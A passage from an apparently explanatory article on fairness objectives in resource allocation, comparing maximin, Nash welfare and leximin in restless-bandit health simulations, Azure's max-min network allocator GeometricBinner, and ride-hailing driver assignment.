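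A small example compares this with the alternatives. With b units of help, the first group's reward is 2b + 1 and the second's is 4(b + 1), and there are two units to give:

| Objective | Units to each group | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 0 and 2 | 1 and 12 | 13 |
| Nash welfare | 1 and 1 | 3 and 8 | 11 |
| Maximin | 2 and 0 | 5 and 4 | 9 |

The groups start with 1 and 4, so maximin gives the first unit to the first group. That group then has 3, still less than 4, so it gets the second unit too. Maximin loses 31 per cent of the maximum total, and Nash welfare loses 15 per cent. Part of the maximin loss comes from indivisible units. If the planner could split them, each group would have 4.67 and the total would be 9.33.

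### What the three simulations found

Killian and colleagues compared the objectives in three simulated programmes, each lasting 20 rounds and repeated with 25 random seeds. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient of the groups' average rewards.

| Simulation | People | Helped per round | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 100 | 10, 20 or 33 | five, differing in response to help |
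| Maternal health | 200 | 60 | three, differing in response to calls |
| Digital diabetes | 300 | 75 | six, by age and sex |

In the synthetic programme with 20 units of help, the Gini coefficient was about 20 times lower under maximin than under the total-reward rule, and about 10 times lower under Nash welfare. Total reward hardly fell in either case. In the maternal health programme, which models how mothers respond to an automated telephone service, inequality fell by a factor of two to four and total reward fell by at most 15 per cent. In the diabetes programme, all three objectives produced almost the same total reward when the reward was blood-sugar control alone or an equal mix of control and engagement. Maximin reduced inequality by factors of 1.5 and 2.5 in those two cases.

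The diabetes result is less informative about real patients than its data sources suggest. The researchers used the insurance records of 35,000 patients to estimate how blood sugar changes without the programme, and took dropout rates from a national diabetes prevention programme. But they had no public data on how much the programme helps patients of different ages, so they assumed boosts of 25, 50 and 75 per cent for the three age groups. The total reward given up for fairness depends heavily on these differences between age groups.

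A group's average may also rise without any gain for its worst-off members, because the method still follows the Whittle index within each group. Li and Varakantham found that this index can leave the same people without help throughout.

Without adjustment, Nash welfare also gave the smallest group far too much of the budget. It favours larger percentage gains, and one unit of help raises the total reward of a group of five by a larger percentage than that of a similar group of 25. Killian and colleagues corrected this by adding copies of people to the smaller groups until all groups were the same size, dividing the budget, and then scaling each group's share to match the group's real size.

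### Help that changes nothing

Maximin lost much more in the synthetic programme when the budget rose to 33 units. The reason lies in the chances that the designers gave each group of being in the good state in the next round:

| Group | People | No help, now in bad state | No help, now in good state | With help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 5% | 35% | 99% |
| B | 25 | 5% | 10% | 95% |
| C | 5 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
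| D and E | 45 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Without help, members of A, B and C spend only 5 to 7 per cent of their time in the good state, so the first units go to them. By a rough long-run calculation, 17 units per round should be enough to bring all three groups up to 40 per cent. Groups D and E are then the worst off, so the method gives them every remaining unit, even though help has no effect on them. This wastes about three units of a budget of 20, and about 16 units, or nearly half, of a budget of 33.

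Killian and colleagues attribute the loss to maximin's uncompromising focus on the worst-off. In this simulation, though, that focus doesn't help the worst-off, because the minimum is stuck at 40 per cent. Leximin would spend the remaining help on A, B and C, as Nash welfare does. The experiment therefore measures the reward lost by leaving ties unbroken, not by putting the worst-off first.

There would be a real sacrifice only if help had little effect. If help raised the chances in D and E from 40 to 41 per cent, leximin would also give them the extra units, and most of the lost reward would be given up to gain that one percentage point.

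### Later work on restless bandits

More recent methods are not limited to plain maximin. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses a generalised Gini function, which sorts people's expected rewards from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum, with the largest weight on the lowest reward. Equal weights give the ordinary average, and putting all the weight on the lowest reward gives maximin. In the example with totals of 13, 11 and 9, the planner chooses the allocation with a total of 13 if the worse-off group has less than two-thirds of the weight, and the one with a total of 9 if it has more than three-quarters. Between those weights, the planner chooses the allocation with a total of 11, which gives each group one unit.

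*Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) studies a platform whose resources many participants share, under a broad class of objectives that includes maximin. If all the participants behave according to the same probabilities, the planner can solve the fair problem by maximising the platform's reward plus the average participant's reward, using only policies that treat participants symmetrically. Fast methods designed for total reward can therefore solve it. This extends the case of identical users, where maximin gives up no total reward, to people whose conditions change over time, but it does not cover groups like A and D, which respond differently.

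Sharma and Meshram (2026), in *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling*, guarantee each group a long-run rate of completed jobs, using a "virtual queue" that adjusts the groups' priorities over time. In their numerical examples, fairness reduced profit by less as server capacity grew, whereas Killian and colleagues found that maximin gave up more reward as the budget grew. This difference makes sense because the planner can use any capacity left after meeting the guarantees for profit, while a maximin planner always favours the group that has least.

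### Sharing networks and computing clusters

Operators of large computer networks use max-min fairness every day. Their problem is simpler in one respect, because services state how much capacity they want and the planner does not have to learn what it is worth. *Solving Max-Min Fair Resource Allocations Quickly on Large Graphs* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of allocation algorithms called Soroush. Microsoft deployed one of them on the network that connects its Azure data centres.

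An allocation is max-min fair in their sense if no connection can get more without taking capacity from another that has the same amount or less. This is a form of leximin, so capacity that the worst-off connection cannot use goes to others. The exact method raises the lowest rate as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on, solving a separate optimisation problem each time. On a network with hundreds of routers, this can take longer than the five minutes each allocation is meant to last.

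Delay in computing an allocation worsens results under any objective. In a five-hour record of Azure traffic, a method that took ten minutes instead of five carried 10 to 30 per cent less traffic and was 20 to 60 per cent less fair, because it divided capacity according to outdated requests.

In principle, one calculation could replace the whole sequence. The planner would sort the rates from lowest to highest and give them weights of 1, ε, ε² and so on, where ε is a small number. But with ε at 0.1 and 1,000 connections, the last weight is 10⁻⁹⁹⁹, far too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. The algorithm that Microsoft chose, GeometricBinner, therefore applies the weights to bands of capacity:

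1. Divide each connection's possible rate into bands, with each upper limit a fixed multiple α of the one before.
2. Give capacity in lower bands more weight than capacity in higher bands.
3. Maximise the weighted total in a single linear programme.

Every connection gets between 1/α and α times its exact fair rate. With α = 2, the value used in most of the tests, a connection could in theory get only half of its fair rate. Within a band the planner maximises the total rate, so α sets the balance between fairness and total rate.

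During a month of use at Azure, GeometricBinner ran 2.4 times as fast as the previous allocator on average, with no loss of fairness or traffic. This is strong evidence that a max-min rule can work at a large scale. It does not show how much total reward the rule gives up, because the previous allocator also aimed at max-min fairness and nobody ran a rule that maximises total reward for comparison.

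Simulations by Namyar and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, from more than 640 experiments on different networks and traffic patterns. Under light loads all the methods carried similar amounts of traffic, since there was enough capacity for nearly every request. Under heavy loads, GeometricBinner and Microsoft's older method carried more than the exact max-min allocation, probably because they were less fair. Using fewer bands also raised the total and reduced fairness. Fairness therefore lowers the total when capacity is scarce, but these comparisons do not show how far the exact allocation falls below the maximum.

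A better algorithm can sometimes improve both fairness and efficiency. In simulations of computing jobs competing for graphics processors, GeometricBinner was more than 10 per cent fairer and more than 30 per cent more efficient than the standard version of Gavel, an existing scheduler. Some of the reward apparently given up for fairness may therefore be lost because of a poor approximation.

Because network operators know the requests, they could measure the actual loss in total reward without experimenting on customers. They would only need to compute the max-min and the total-maximising allocations for the same five minutes of recorded traffic. They would still have to assume that customers ask for the same capacity under both rules.

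### Passengers and drivers

That assumption is harder to defend for ride-hailing, where a platform assigns passengers to drivers and both can react. *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* gives the example of a driver left without passengers, an outcome that Nash welfare discourages.

Assigning a passenger to the driver who has earned least, instead of the nearest driver, usually means the driver travels further to the pickup. The loss in total reward may be small if drivers move around the city all day, because the driver who has earned least will often be close to some passenger, much as every user in the random market is sometimes the best match. If some drivers work only in quiet suburbs, they resemble user B, and the loss persists however many trips there are.

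A researcher can replay a day of recorded trips under several assignment rules and compare total and lowest earnings for the same passengers. But the record contains only trips taken under the platform's existing prices and waiting times. If a fairer rule makes passengers wait longer, some will cancel, and if it raises earnings in the suburbs, more drivers may go there. A live trial would capture these reactions. To attribute them to the rule, the platform would have to assign rules at random to whole cities or days, because drivers working under different rules in the same streets would compete for the same passengers.
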